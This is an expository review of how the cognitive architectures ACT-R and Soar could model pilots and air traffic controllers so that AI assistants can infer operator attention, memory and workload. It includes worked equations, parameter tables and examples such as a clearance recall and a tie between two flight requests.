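# Cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar as models of human operators for AI assistants

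## Why an AI assistant would need a model of its operator

A cognitive architecture, such as the long-running ACT-R or Soar, is a computer program that implements a theory of how the mind perceives, remembers, decides and acts. It becomes an operator model when it is given the knowledge a job requires. With an airline pilot's procedures, for example, it simulates a pilot who reads instruments, recalls procedures and takes time over each step. Engineers first wanted operator models for testing designs and for military exercises. An AI assistant could also run one while the real person works, which would give it some basis for estimating what that person has noticed and when to step in.

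An assistant's need for a model of its operator is clearest when the operator doesn't respond to an alarm. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and in less than a minute the pilots' inputs had taken the aircraft outside its safe limits. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot at the controls mentioned it, and the crew never carried out the recovery manoeuvre. Even with the flight recorders, investigators could only list possible reasons. One pilot was busy calling the captain back to the cockpit and may not have noticed the warning. The other was struggling to control the aircraft and probably had little attention left for anything else. The warning had also sounded briefly earlier, which may have made it seem false.

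An assistant in that cockpit would have had seconds to choose among these explanations, and each calls for different help. A pilot who missed the alarm needs it repeated in another form, while one who heard it and dismissed it needs a reason to believe it. An overloaded pilot needs some work taken away, and a louder alarm would only add to the load. Yet the assistant would observe only that the pilot had not responded. Klaproth, Vernaleken and colleagues (2020), in *Tracing Pilots’ Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*, try to narrow this gap in knowledge about the pilot by combining brain recordings with an ACT-R model of correct procedure.

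### The operator as supervisor

An operator is a person who runs or supervises a system, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a worker in a power station control room. Much of this work is now supervisory control. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, defines supervisory control as work in which the human sets the goals, checks that the automation is doing what it should, diagnoses difficulties and intervenes when something goes wrong.

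People who work with automation tend to be slower to detect and understand problems than people doing the task themselves. Human factors researchers call this being "out of the loop". *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) traces out-of-the-loop accidents to poor displays, lapses of vigilance and a loss of mental engagement. One study that Endsley cites found 26 accidents at major air carriers from 1972 to 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. Better engineering does not obviously help, because the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its overseer is to be ready when it fails. Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum".

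The out-of-the-loop operator has lost situation awareness. The standard definition has three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot might see that one fuel tank is emptying faster than the other, realise that it is leaking, and foresee that the aircraft will not reach its destination. Each level depends on the one before it, and most failures seem to occur at the first. In a study of pilot errors that Klaproth and colleagues cite, incorrect perception accounted for 70.3% and incorrect comprehension for another 20.3%.

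An assistant cannot rely on asking operators about their state, so it has to infer that state from other evidence. Researchers who question operators in simulators must either freeze the scenario or add to the operator's work while it runs. People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how much people knew about their situation and how much they thought they knew. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the car's autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported growing more complacent.

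Workload complicates the inference. It means the demand that a task places on a person's limited mental capacity, although *Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the literature, finds no universally accepted definition. Some researchers locate workload in the task, others in the interaction between the task and the individual's resources. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* applies this distinction to control rooms. A tired controller and a fresh one may face identical traffic, but their workload differs only on the second view. A simulation of the job most directly estimates the task's demand, and it needs further information to account for the controller's tiredness.

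Reducing an operator's workload can also hurt performance. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* reports that performance follows an inverted U as workload increases, with more errors both when a task bores people and when it overwhelms them. An assistant that took over every task it could would push its operator toward boredom and more errors.

### How much the machine does, and who decides

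A task's level of automation is how much control the automation has over it. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-step scale, running from a human who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the scale by applying it separately to four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A system can then rank high on the first stage and low on the last, such as a radar display that detects aircraft but doesn't steer them. In *Designing by Degree*, naval experts who were shown several designs for controlling an uncrewed vessel judged a mixture of levels across stages the most realistic.

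Critics of levels-of-automation scales object that they fix the division of labour in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that levels can change from minute to minute and that a designer has to choose a level with or without a scale. The National Academies committee broadly sides with the defenders. That seems right when the levels are used as a vocabulary, but less so when they are used to predict performance. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of studies in realistic process-control simulators, write that human factors models "have shown little utility in predicting performance outcomes". Anyone who proposes to put a model of the operator inside an assistant faces the same challenge.

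Adaptive automation changes how much it does according to the situation or the operator's state. If the operator makes the change, the automation is usually called "adaptable." The National Academies list five possible triggers for adaptive automation: the clock, a critical event, a drop in the person's performance, a physiological signal, or a model of the human. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System responds to a critical event, taking the controls when a fighter is about to hit terrain. The National Academies committee notes that the system has been credited with saving several lives.

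That system does not need to know what the pilot is thinking, because when the ground is seconds away it hardly matters whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at a map. An operator model is worth building when there is time to help in more than one way and the right way depends on why the operator has not acted.

### Newell's programme

The idea of simulating a whole mind, rather than one faculty at a time, comes mainly from Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence. Psychologists had found many regularities in behaviour. Fitts' law, for example, predicts how long a person takes to move a pointer to a target from the target's distance and size. Another regularity is that the time people need to decide whether an item was on a memorised list grows in proportion to the list's length. Newell complained that psychologists explained each regularity with its own "microtheory"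 and never had to fit it together with the others, even though one mind produces all the behaviour. Several of these microtheories are needed to explain how a pilot hears a warning, recalls the procedure and reaches for a switch within a few seconds.

Newell's remedy was to attempt a unified theory of cognition, a single set of mechanisms that would account for the whole range. Around 1980 he and two students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, began building Soar as a candidate. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, explain the central distinction by comparison with a word processor. The program offers a fixed set of functions, and with them a user can write a letter or a calculus textbook. In the same way a cognitive architecture is fixed, and the knowledge loaded into it varies with the job. They put it as an equation:

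behaviour = architecture × content

With no content there is no behaviour. ACT-R knows nothing about aircraft until a modeller supplies it.

Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) point out in *Symbolic architectures for cognition* that if the mind's architecture worked perfectly, it would be invisible, because an observer could predict what people do from their goals, their surroundings and what they know. It becomes visible where performance falls short of that ideal, in slow responses, memory errors and slips. An assistant can get the ideal behavior from the procedures manual, which lists what a pilot should do when a fuel pump fails. A model of the architecture is supposed to predict how long a human pilot will take to do it and which step the pilot is likely to miss.

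In 1989, Newell listed demanding requirements, from flexible behaviour and real-time operation to language, learning and a sense of self. John Anderson, who developed ACT-R, and his colleague Christian Lebiere later distilled Newell's lists into twelve criteria in *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition* (2004). An operator model can do without a sense of self, but real-time operation in a detailed, changing environment is harder to give up.

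### Rules and working memory

Both ACT-R and Soar store know-how as if-then rules, called production rules. A simulated pilot might have the rule "if the goal is to keep the fuel balanced, and the right tank reads well below the left, then open the fuel-imbalance checklist." The program compares the "if" parts with the contents of working memory, which temporarily holds what the simulated person is attending to or thinking about. When a rule matches, it can fire, which changes working memory or moves a hand or an eye and so allows other rules to match. A long run of these steps produces the simulated person's behaviour. ACT-R fires one rule at a time and calculates how long each memory takes to retrieve. In Soar, many rules can fire together to propose possible steps, called operators (not to be confused with human operators), and the program selects one.

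Even this sketch distinguishes the three explanations for the unanswered alarm. If the simulated pilot misses the alarm, it never enters working memory, and no rule that depends on it can match. If the pilot discounts it, it enters working memory and a rule classifies it as spurious. If the pilot is busy, the alarm is in working memory and the right rule is available, but the model keeps selecting other rules. The pilot doesn't respond at first in any of these cases, but the models would behave differently a few seconds later.

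In ACT-R, a modeller writes the initial knowledge, including the rules, by hand and sets the starting values of many numerical parameters, according to the National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998). Lehman and colleagues point out that this content is itself a theory of what a particular person knows. When the simulated pilot behaves differently from the real one, the fault may therefore lie in the architecture, the hand-written knowledge or the pilot.

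*Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), a critique of Newell's programme, raises the related problem of "irrelevant specification". A working program must settle many details that the psychological theory leaves open, so it is hard to tell how much of a good fit is due to the theory. This is a serious problem for psychology. It would not matter to the user of an assistant as long as the predictions were right, but it would matter in situations nobody had tested, and emergencies are often untested situations.

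### Three uses of an operator model

The oldest use of operator models is in design, where engineers run simulated operators through a planned cockpit or console to see where they fall behind. The National Research Council panel reviewed eleven architectures for military simulation and mentioned early efforts to model tactical officers on submarines and radar operators on warships. A model of a typical operator is good enough for this purpose. The panel noted that some ACT-R models could run up to 100 times faster than real time on the desktop computers of 1998, so a designer could try many scenarios in an afternoon.

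Live monitoring requires more of a model, which must run while the person works, receive the same events, and produce predictions that software compares with the person's actions. In *Cognitive Models as a Computational Correlate of Theory of Mind*, Blaha proposes cognitive models as the machine's counterpart to theory of mind, the human ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. Blaha argues that a machine trained only to recognise patterns of action can react to a teammate, but that anticipating one takes some representation of the teammate's goals and beliefs. Blaha does not test the proposal experimentally, and leaves open whether it requires a complete architecture or something smaller. Either way, a model of a typical operator is no longer enough. *Future Directions in Human Machine Teaming Workshop* (Laird, Ranganath and Gershman, 2019) summarises discussions among researchers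 who wanted models that fit one individual and follow that individual through a task.

In the most ambitious use, the assistant uses the model to make its own decisions. Klaproth and colleagues suggest simulating the consequences of a missed alert, so that the assistant speaks up only about the missed alerts that will matter. By 1998 developers were already using COGNET, another of the frameworks in the National Research Council review, mainly to build models of users for intelligent interfaces. Mistakes are more serious in this use than in design work, where a bad simulation can be thrown away, because a pilot has to deal with a bad intervention in flight.

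### From a job to a handoff

Suppose an assistant is to help a pilot manage fuel. A modeller first has to represent the task's goals and rules, and the gauges and their positions on the panel. Running this model shows which mental resources are in use at each moment, which gives an estimate of the pilot's workload. The assistant must then track the actual pilot, correcting the simulation as the pilot looks at a gauge or presses a switch. A difference between the pilot's behaviour and the model's predictions counts as an anomaly, whatever its cause. The last step is to decide on a handoff, which transfers control of the task from the pilot to the assistant or the reverse.

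An error at one step in this chain can cause errors at later steps. If an experienced pilot uses a sensible shortcut that the modeller never heard about, the simulation lacks the rule, the shortcut registers as an anomaly, and the assistant takes over from a pilot who was doing fine. As a rough illustration, if each of the five steps were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, the whole sequence would be right about 59% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a cautious handoff rule can compensate for some of them, but good results at one step are still weak evidence that the assistant as a whole works well.

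Demand for such assistants is likely to grow, because AI agents increasingly do the work and leave people to set goals, check results and step in. Manual trades are changing in a similar way. *Toward an Integrated Cognitive-Ergonomic Architecture for Human-Machine Interaction* (Lenat, Cheminat and colleagues, 2026) describes robots spreading through industry to make up for a shortage of skilled workers and to spare people harmful jobs such as welding.

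Most operator models come from consoles, cockpits and cars, which have fixed displays and written procedures. Much of a welder's skill is manual, and a person overseeing AI agents may have no settled procedure to follow. Lenat and colleagues want to apply ideas from ACT-R and Soar to welding, but they have not yet validated their architecture. They also concede that if an operator meets a situation unlike any known one, their model would need substantial adaptation, which may not be feasible.

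## How ACT-R simulates an operator

ACT-R is better suited to simulating console work than manual work such as welding, because of how it developed. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, trace the architecture to HAM, a 1973 simulation of human memory, and think it still models memory best. Developers added simulated eyes and hands only in the late 1990s, designing them for psychology experiments in which a volunteer watches a screen and presses keys. Pilots do something quite similar when they hear an altitude clearance (a controller's permission to fly to a given height), remember it and type it into the flight computer.

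### One cycle

ACT-R consists of modules that each handle one kind of information. Some are for seeing, hearing, speaking and moving the hands. Others handle declarative memory (remembered facts), the current goal, and the problem state, which is the intermediate information a person holds in mind partway through a task. Modules communicate through buffers, each of which holds a single chunk, a small unit of declarative knowledge such as "cleared to 7,000 feet". The vision module has two buffers, one for where an object is and one for what it is.

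Production rules can read the buffers but not the workings of the modules behind them. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) compares this with ordinary awareness. People are aware of the object they are attending to and the fact they have just recalled, but not of everything in view or everything they know.

Suppose the pilot finishes a checklist and turns to the flight computer to enter the clearance. The goal buffer now holds "enter the cleared altitude", and the retrieval buffer, which receives memories, is empty. ACT-R compares its production rules with the buffers and finds one that matches: if the goal is to enter the cleared altitude and the retrieval buffer is empty, then request the clearance from memory. The rule takes 50 milliseconds (ms) to fire and sends the request to the memory module.

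When the clearance arrives in the retrieval buffer, a second rule matches and sends a command to press the first key. That rule takes another 50 ms. The hand then needs 50 ms to prepare the movement, 50 ms to start it and 100 ms to complete it. Preparation takes 200 ms if the previous keystroke used the other hand. The other modules can work at the same time, so the eyes can move to the altimeter while a memory retrieval is still running.

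Anderson and colleagues note that several other architectures, including Soar, have converged on a minimum time for one step of thought that is about the same as ACT-R's 50 ms cycle. Ritter and colleagues, however, give a range of 30 to 300 ms for Soar.

### Why doing two things causes delays

Two limits in this design cause delays. A buffer holds one chunk, so the simulated pilot can recall only one fact or identify only one object at a time. Unlike Soar, ACT-R also fires only one rule per cycle, even when several match.

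The one-rule limit adds little delay by itself. In an experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, volunteers practised naming the pitch of a tone and pressing a key to show the position of a mark. The tasks took 445 and 279 ms separately, and 456 and 283 ms together. An ACT-R model reproduced this small slowdown because the two tasks needed the production system at slightly different moments. For well-practised tasks that use different senses and limbs, the longest delay ACT-R predicts is 50 ms. Critics of the central bottleneck idea later estimated the longest delay at 20 to 40 ms, but found that 50 ms was within the possible range.

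Holding two problem states is much harder. *The Neural Correlates of Problem States* (Borst, Taatgen and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which volunteers alternated between subtracting one column of digits and entering one letter of a word. The easy versions required no memory of earlier steps. In the hard versions, volunteers had to remember whether they had borrowed a ten, or which word they were spelling and how far they had got. When both tasks were hard, speed and accuracy fell by more than the combined effects of making each task hard on its own. Listening to a story at the same time made little difference. The interference depended much more on which mental resource the tasks shared than on the number of tasks.

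To explain this, Borst and colleagues used threaded cognition, an extension of ACT-R by Salvucci and Taatgen (2008) that lets several tasks run at once and take turns using each module. The model can hold only one problem state at a time, so at every switch it has to retrieve the other task's state from memory and then spend 200 ms installing it. Sometimes it retrieves an out-of-date state and makes a mistake. The model fitted the response times and errors closely. The researchers also used it to predict brain activity before scanning new volunteers, but only some of these predictions were correct.

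In a cockpit, a half-finished fuel calculation and a half-entered route change would compete in the same way. Writing down the fuel figure should relieve the conflict, because information the pilot can see does not need to occupy the problem state.

### Remembering a clearance

Whether the simulated pilot still remembers the clearance depends on the chunk's activation. The main part of this is base-level activation, B, which reflects how often and how recently the pilot has used the memory:

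B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Each t is the number of seconds since an occasion when the pilot heard or recalled the clearance, and d is the decay rate. Each occasion leaves a trace that fades quickly at first and then slowly, and the traces add up. Anderson and Lael Schooler arrived at this form in 1991 by studying how often and how recently people had needed a piece of information before they needed it again. The expression tracks the log odds that an item will be needed again, so in this theory people are more likely to forget what they are less likely to need.

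The current context and some random noise make up the rest of the activation:

A = B + (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …) + noise

The part in brackets is called spreading activation. Each S is the strength of association between the chunk and one element of the current goal, and each W is the attention that element receives. With n elements, each W is normally 1/n. S is often set to 2 − ln(fan), where fan is the number of facts linked to the element.

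Retrieval succeeds if the activation is above a threshold, τ. The noise makes this a matter of chance, so if A now stands for the activation before noise, the probability of retrieval is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − τ)/s))

where exp(x) means e to the power x, and s sets the amount of noise.

Suppose the controller gave the clearance 100 seconds ago and the other pilot repeated it 4 seconds ago. This example leaves out context for now and uses d = 0.5, τ = −1 and s = 0.25.

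- The traces are 4^−0.5 = 0.5 and 100^−0.5 = 0.1, which add up to 0.6.
- Activation is ln 0.6 = −0.51.
- The distance above threshold, divided by the noise, is (−0.51 + 1)/0.25 = 1.96.
- The probability of retrieval is 1/(1 + exp(−1.96)) = 0.88.

After another 300 seconds without rehearsal, the traces are 304 and 400 seconds old and have shrunk to 0.057 and 0.050. Activation is now ln 0.107 = −2.23. The same calculation gives (−2.23 + 1)/0.25 = −4.93 and a retrieval probability of about 0.007.

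With these settings, most of the loss comes early. The simulated pilot has only an even chance of remembering the clearance after 10 more seconds, and less than one chance in ten after a minute. These odds seem too low for a real pilot, who would repeat the clearance silently, read it back or write it down. Each repetition adds a memory trace, so if someone mentions the altitude again at the end of the five minutes, the probability of recall 4 seconds later is back to 0.88.

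Context can also help the pilot recall the clearance. Suppose the goal has two elements and one of them, "altitude", is linked only to this clearance. That element adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the clearance's activation, which raises the chance of recall after five minutes from 0.007 to 0.28. If the pilot has heard three altitudes on this flight, the same cue adds only 0.5 × (2 − ln 3) = 0.45, and the chance is 0.04. An air traffic controller who handles a dozen aircraft would get even less help from this cue.

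In one experiment that Anderson and colleagues modelled, volunteers spent ten days learning to recognise sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". They responded more slowly when the person and the place appeared in several sentences, which psychologists call the fan effect. Practice reduced the effect but did not remove it. The model's predicted response times had a correlation of 0.986 with the volunteers' times.

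Activation also determines how long a successful retrieval takes:

T = F × exp(−A)

F is a scaling factor. Anderson and colleagues report that F was near 0.35 × exp(τ) across many earlier models, so a memory right at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds to retrieve. For the clearance, this gives F = 0.129, and recall at the start of the example takes 0.129/0.6 = 0.21 seconds. With the two rule firings and the keystroke, the pilot presses the first key about half a second after turning to the task.

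### Forgetting and misremembering

In 1994 Lebiere, Anderson and Reder used this mechanism to reproduce the errors people made when solving simple algebra problems while remembering a string of digits. They produced errors of omission by cutting off retrievals that took too long. If the simulated pilot fails to recall the clearance, a rule might make the pilot ask the controller to repeat the message. Ritter and colleagues note that the model stops running if the modeller has written no rule for this case.

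For errors of commission, Lebiere, Anderson and Reder let the model accept a chunk that matched the request imperfectly. ACT-R subtracts a penalty from such a chunk's activation, and the penalty is smaller when the two are more alike. The chunk can still win if it is active enough. Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson, in *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*, give the probability of retrieving chunk i when several are competing:

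P(i) = exp(Aᵢ/s) / (exp(τ/s) + the sum of exp(Aₖ/s) over all the candidates)

Suppose 2 seconds ago the pilot heard the controller clear another aircraft, with a similar call sign, to a different altitude. The chunk for that clearance has a base-level activation of −0.35. If the mismatch lowers its activation by 0.5, to −0.85, compared with −0.51 for the right clearance, the model retrieves the right altitude 71% of the time, the other aircraft's altitude 19%, and nothing 10%.

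An assistant would have more trouble detecting the 19% of cases in which the pilot recalls the wrong altitude than the 10% in which the pilot forgets it. A pilot who has forgotten the altitude is likely to pause or ask, but one who recalls the wrong altitude simply enters it. Recalling the wrong altitude takes about 0.30 seconds instead of 0.21, so an assistant could not detect the mistake from the timing.

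The timing of retrieval failures is one of the weaker parts of the theory. Standard ACT-R stops trying to retrieve a memory after a fixed time, 0.35 seconds in this example, but people give up sooner when the memory is weaker. Dimov points out in *A Familiarity-dependent Retrieval Threshold in ACT-R* that the usual equations don't capture this, and proposes a threshold that depends on how familiar the cue seems.

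### Choosing between rules

Often more than one rule matches. The pilot could recall the altitude or look at a note of it. ACT-R gives each rule a utility, U, and updates it whenever a reward follows:

new U = old U + α × [(R − Δt) − old U]

R is the reward, Δt is the time in seconds between the rule firing and the reward, and α is the learning rate, which is 0.2 by default according to *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI on Human-AI* (2025). *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (Stocco, Mitsopoulos et al., 2024) gives the terms in the square brackets in the opposite order, but that must be a mistake, since it would push utility away from the reward.

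Say that entering the altitude earns a reward of 10, and that it takes 1 second from memory and 1.5 seconds from the note. Starting from zero, the utility of the memory rule goes to 1.8 after one success and 3.24 after two, and eventually settles near 9. The rule for reading the note settles near 8.5. The program adds noise to both and fires whichever comes out higher:

P(i) = exp(Uᵢ/t) / the sum of exp(Uⱼ/t) over all the matching rules

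Here t sets the noise in utility. When t is 0.5, a typical value, the simulated pilot relies on memory 73% of the time and looks at the note the other 27%.

Earlier versions of ACT-R calculated utility from the estimated chance of success and the time needed, but the choice was noisy in the same way. Anderson and colleagues applied that version to an experiment in which people guessed which of two buttons would light up. One button lit up 90% of the time, so always guessing it would have been best. But people tend to guess each button about as often as it lights up, and with enough practice the model would have chosen the more likely button 86% of the time. Even a well-trained simulated operator will therefore sometimes take the worse option for no reason an observer could find.

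Practice also changes the rules. When two rules often fire in succession, ACT-R can merge them into one, with any fact they retrieved built in. Anderson and colleagues tested this on a simulation of a warship's radar console, where 16 volunteers learned to identify aircraft over two days. At first the model took 1.738 seconds between the last two keystrokes of an identification, because it retrieved the instructions, failed to retrieve the position of "save" on the menu, and then searched for it. By the end it took 0.300 seconds, because it pressed a single key instead of going through those steps. The volunteers' times fell in much the same way.

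### Where the numbers come from

Some of the usual parameter values are based on decades of experiments, while others are only software defaults.

| Parameter | Usual value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time per rule firing | 50 ms | Agreement among several architectures |
| Time to encode a visible object | 85 ms | Default in ACT-R's visual module |
| Hand movement times | 50 to 200 ms per stage | EPIC, an architecture that specialises in perception and movement |
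| Decay, d | 0.5 | Fits to many memory experiments |
| Activation noise, s | 0.2 to 0.8 | Recommended range; the software leaves noise off by default |
| Retrieval threshold, τ | 0 by default | Modellers usually estimate it for each task |
| Latency factor, F | 1 by default, or 0.35 × exp(τ) | A regularity across earlier models |
| Learning rate, α | 0.2 | Software default |
| Utility noise, t | About 0.5 | Common practice in earlier simulations |

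Decay is one of the few parameters with a strongly recommended value, according to *Run ACT-R Simulation*, an online tool for running models. The threshold is much less settled. In the clearance example, raising it from −1 to the software's default of 0 lowers the initial chance of recall from 0.88 to 0.11. Noise matters less. Anderson and colleagues call 0.4 typical, while Taatgen and colleagues prefer about 0.25. Using 0.4 instead of 0.25 changes the two probabilities in the example from 0.88 and 0.007 to 0.77 and 0.04. An assistant that relied on such a model would therefore judge whether the pilot remembers the altitude largely from a threshold that someone had to estimate for the task.

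The freedom to adjust parameters has drawn criticism since the 1970s, because a model with enough of them can fit almost any data. Wong, Cokely and Schooler's *An Online Database of ACT-R Parameters* counts 62 numerical parameters in version 6.0. The 44 published studies it examines changed almost six each on average, most often the retrieval threshold. The radar console model fitted only two parameters to the data, the retrieval threshold and the time needed to understand a label, and took the rest from earlier work. However, it assumed that volunteers never forgot the instructions.

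### Why one run is not enough

In a single run of the clearance example, the simulated pilot either remembers the altitude or forgets it, so one run is not enough to estimate the 0.88 probability of remembering. Modellers run the same model many times and compare the spread of results with the spread among real people. In 100 runs, the pilot would remember about 88 times. Rare errors need many more runs. If a slip has a one in a thousand chance of occurring in each run, it will not occur at all in more than a third of 1,000-run simulations.

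Repeated runs also let researchers estimate how probable a particular person's response was under the model. Stocco and colleagues recommend judging models by this probability, known as the likelihood, rather than by the average size of their errors. None of the 15 ACT-R journal papers they found from the previous two years did so.

Noise can't account for every difference between people, though. With noise alone, simulated pilots differ only by chance. If one pilot has a consistently better memory than another, or knows a shortcut, the modeller has to change the parameters or the rules. A person's parameters can also drift over time. Van der Velde (2022), in *Capturing Dynamic Performance in a Cognitive Model*, uses a separate mathematical model of decision-making to infer a person's memory parameters.

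### What standard ACT-R leaves out

The simulated pilot in these examples is never tired. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that age and lack of sleep may slow the 50 ms cycle, which is fixed in most models. In 2009, Glenn Gunzelmann and colleagues accounted for lack of sleep by connecting ACT-R to a mathematical model of alertness, so that lapses of attention become more common the longer the simulated person goes without sleep.

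ACT-R also lacks a model of stress. Ritter and colleagues list emotion and physiology among the things it still needs. The extension ACT-R/Φ links ACT-R to HumMod, a simulation of the human body, so that the body's stress response can alter memory and the choice of rules. This would matter a great deal in emergencies such as the Air France stall, because a calm simulated pilot would poorly predict how a frightened real one behaves.

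ACT-R works in separate steps, which makes continuous control awkward. Its standard manual module has two hands that operate a keyboard, mouse and joystick, and it accepts one command at a time. Dario Salvucci's 2006 driving model connected ACT-R to a car simulator and approximated steering with a rapid series of small corrections. The model could also predict how dialling a phone affects driving once it was given the knowledge needed to dial. ACT-R doesn't get better at the movements themselves, because it keeps no memory of its motor commands. If rules send commands to the fingers too quickly, the commands can jam and the simulated hands stop moving. Ritter and colleagues report that this is a quirk of the software and isn't meant to represent human behaviour. An assistant that compared a pilot with such a model would need to distinguish software quirks from predictions about the pilot.

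ACT-R also treats the computer screen as the whole visible world. It records locations as screen coordinates, which makes it very hard to represent one object hiding another or a person turning their head. *ACT-R/E* (Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues, 2013) describes a variant from the US Naval Research Laboratory that gives the model a body in three-dimensional space. It adds modules for navigating and for handling objects within reach, and it takes its visual input from a robot's cameras. Its spatial module is deliberately less accurate than the navigation software a robot would normally use, because people tend to think they are closer to landmarks than they are, and a model of them should reproduce that error.

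## How Soar represents a task

When no rule matches the situation, Soar treats the lack of a rule as a new problem and tries to solve it, whereas an ACT-R model stops. This makes Soar attractive for modelling people in control rooms, who often meet situations that their procedures don't settle. A Soar model might also help an assistant estimate where an operator's knowledge is likely to run out.

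Soar represents each step of a task as a Soar operator, which can be mental, such as adding two numbers, or physical, such as speaking on the radio. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains how Soar proposes, chooses and carries out these steps.

### States and problem spaces

Suppose an air traffic controller receives two conflicting requests. The pilot of Flight 12, at 10,000 feet, asks to descend to 7,000. The pilot of Flight 30, at 5,000 feet, asks to climb to 7,000. The airspace is narrow, so only one of the planes can be at 7,000 feet at a time.

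Soar represents the simulated controller's view of this situation as a state in working memory. The state is a network of small facts, each made up of a thing, an attribute and a value. One fact might be "Flight 12, altitude, 10,000 feet". The state also includes the controller's goals and anything the controller has just remembered or worked out.

A Soar operator changes one state into another. Approving Flight 30's request, for example, leads to a state in which Flight 30 is climbing. A problem space consists of the states that the controller could reach and the Soar operators that lead to them. Doing the task means finding a path from the current state to one that meets the goal. A partial description of the goal state is enough, such as "both requests answered and the aircraft safely apart".

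### One decision

Soar runs in repeated decision cycles. At the start of a cycle, new information, such as the two radio requests, enters working memory. Every rule that matches then fires. One rule might record that the two flights have requested the same altitude. Another might propose approving any pilot's request. The proposal rule matches twice, so it proposes two Soar operators, approve-12 and approve-30.

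Further rules can add preferences, which might rank one Soar operator above another, reject one or declare two equal. A preference might also be a number that estimates future reward and changes with experience. Soar uses these numbers only if the other preferences do not settle the choice, so a rule that rejects an unsafe clearance overrides any expected reward.

The rules fire in waves, because one rule's conclusion can allow another to match. If Flight 12's pilot cancels the request, Soar withdraws the proposal to approve it. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one Soar operator. Other rules then apply it, for example by composing the clearance, and Soar sends any commands to the simulated voice or hands.

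An ACT-R rule combines the conditions for an action with the action. Soar splits this knowledge into separate rules for proposing, evaluating and applying a step. A modeller can therefore add a safety rule without rewriting the rules that issue clearances.

### When the rules don't settle the choice

In this example, no rule favours either flight, so Soar reaches a tie impasse. It creates a substate, a temporary workspace linked to the original state. In the substate, the simulated controller can use everything in the original state and try out actions without affecting the real aircraft.

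One way to break the tie is to look ahead. Suppose Flight 30 will reach a ridge in four minutes and can't safely cross it at 5,000 feet. Flight 12 would need 7,000 feet for the next six minutes, while Flight 30 would need it for five. The model tries each approval on a copy of the current state:

- If Flight 12 goes first, it is still at 7,000 feet when Flight 30 reaches the ridge, and Flight 30 is too low.
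- If Flight 30 goes first, it crosses the ridge safely and leaves 7,000 feet a minute later. Flight 12 can then descend.

The model adds a preference for approve-30 to the original state. Soar can now choose, and the substate disappears. The impasse would also have ended if Flight 12's pilot had cancelled the request, because only one proposal would have remained.

Memory can break a tie too. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated baseball pitcher who can't decide between a curve ball and a fast ball. The pitcher recalls a windy game in which a left-handed batter hit a fast ball for a home run, and so chooses the curve ball.

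The National Research Council gives 50 ms for each elementary Soar operator, so looking ahead eight steps to resolve a tie takes the simulated controller an extra 0.4 seconds. The program itself can run hundreds or thousands of times faster than that, so an assistant could have the model's answer before the human controller had finished thinking.

### Learning a rule from the result

Soar learns from an impasse through a process that its developers call chunking, which is unrelated to ACT-R's chunks. The program works backwards from the result to find which facts in the original state it depended on. Those facts become the "if" part of a new rule, and the result becomes the "then" part. In the controller's case, the new rule might be:

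"If two flights want the same altitude, only one can have it, and one flight would reach high ground before the other left that altitude, then prefer the flight approaching high ground."

The next time this happens, the rule fires before the choice, so no tie arises and the simulated controller decides in a single step.

The quality of the learned rule depends on the reasoning that produced it. If the look-ahead did not include Flight 12's fuel level, the new rule won't either. The simulated controller would then favour Flight 30 without further deliberation, even when Flight 12 was running out of fuel.

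Soar also learns faster than people do. It can use a new rule after a single experience, whereas ACT-R has to learn a rule several times before using it. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) reports that close models of human skill learning required changing Soar so that it too had to learn each rule several times. An unmodified Soar model could therefore overestimate how much a trainee controller had learned from one difficult shift.

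### What an impasse could tell an assistant

The type of impasse indicates what kind of knowledge the model lacks, and so what kind of help might be useful.

| Impasse | Example | Possible help |
|---|---|---|
| State no-change: the rules propose nothing | A pilot makes a request that no rule covers | Suggest some actions |
| Tie: the rules propose several steps but don't settle which is best | Flights 12 and 30 both want 7,000 feet | Point out the ridge |
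| Conflict: preferences contradict each other | One rule puts Flight 12 first, and another puts Flight 30 first | Explain which rule has priority |
| Operator no-change: the same Soar operator stays selected | The model decides to reroute Flight 12 but has no rule for doing so | Offer a route |

However, Soar models also reach impasses during smooth, skilled work, so an impasse in the model doesn't show that the real controller is struggling. A model may select "reroute Flight 12" and then use a substate to divide the job into smaller steps, which Laird presents as a normal way to organise a task. An operator no-change impasse can also occur because an action, such as an aircraft's turn, hasn't finished.

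Impasses also depend on how the modeller writes the rules. If a rule declared the two approvals equal, Soar would pick one at random without reaching an impasse, but the real controller's decision would be no easier. If the modeller left out a rule that every experienced controller knows, the model would get stuck where a real controller would act at once. To validate impasses as a measure of difficulty, researchers would need to show that impasses occur where people doing the same job pause, make errors or report difficulty. No published study appears to have done this with live operators.

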